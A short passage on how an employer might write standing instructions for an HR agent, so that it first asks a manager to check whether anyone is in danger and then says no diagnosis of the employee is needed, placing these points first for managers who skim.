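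An employer could write most of a sound answer into its HR agent's standing instructions. The agent would first ask the manager to check whether anyone is in danger, then explain that the manager doesn't need to diagnose the employee. These points would come first because a busy manager may read only the first few lines.
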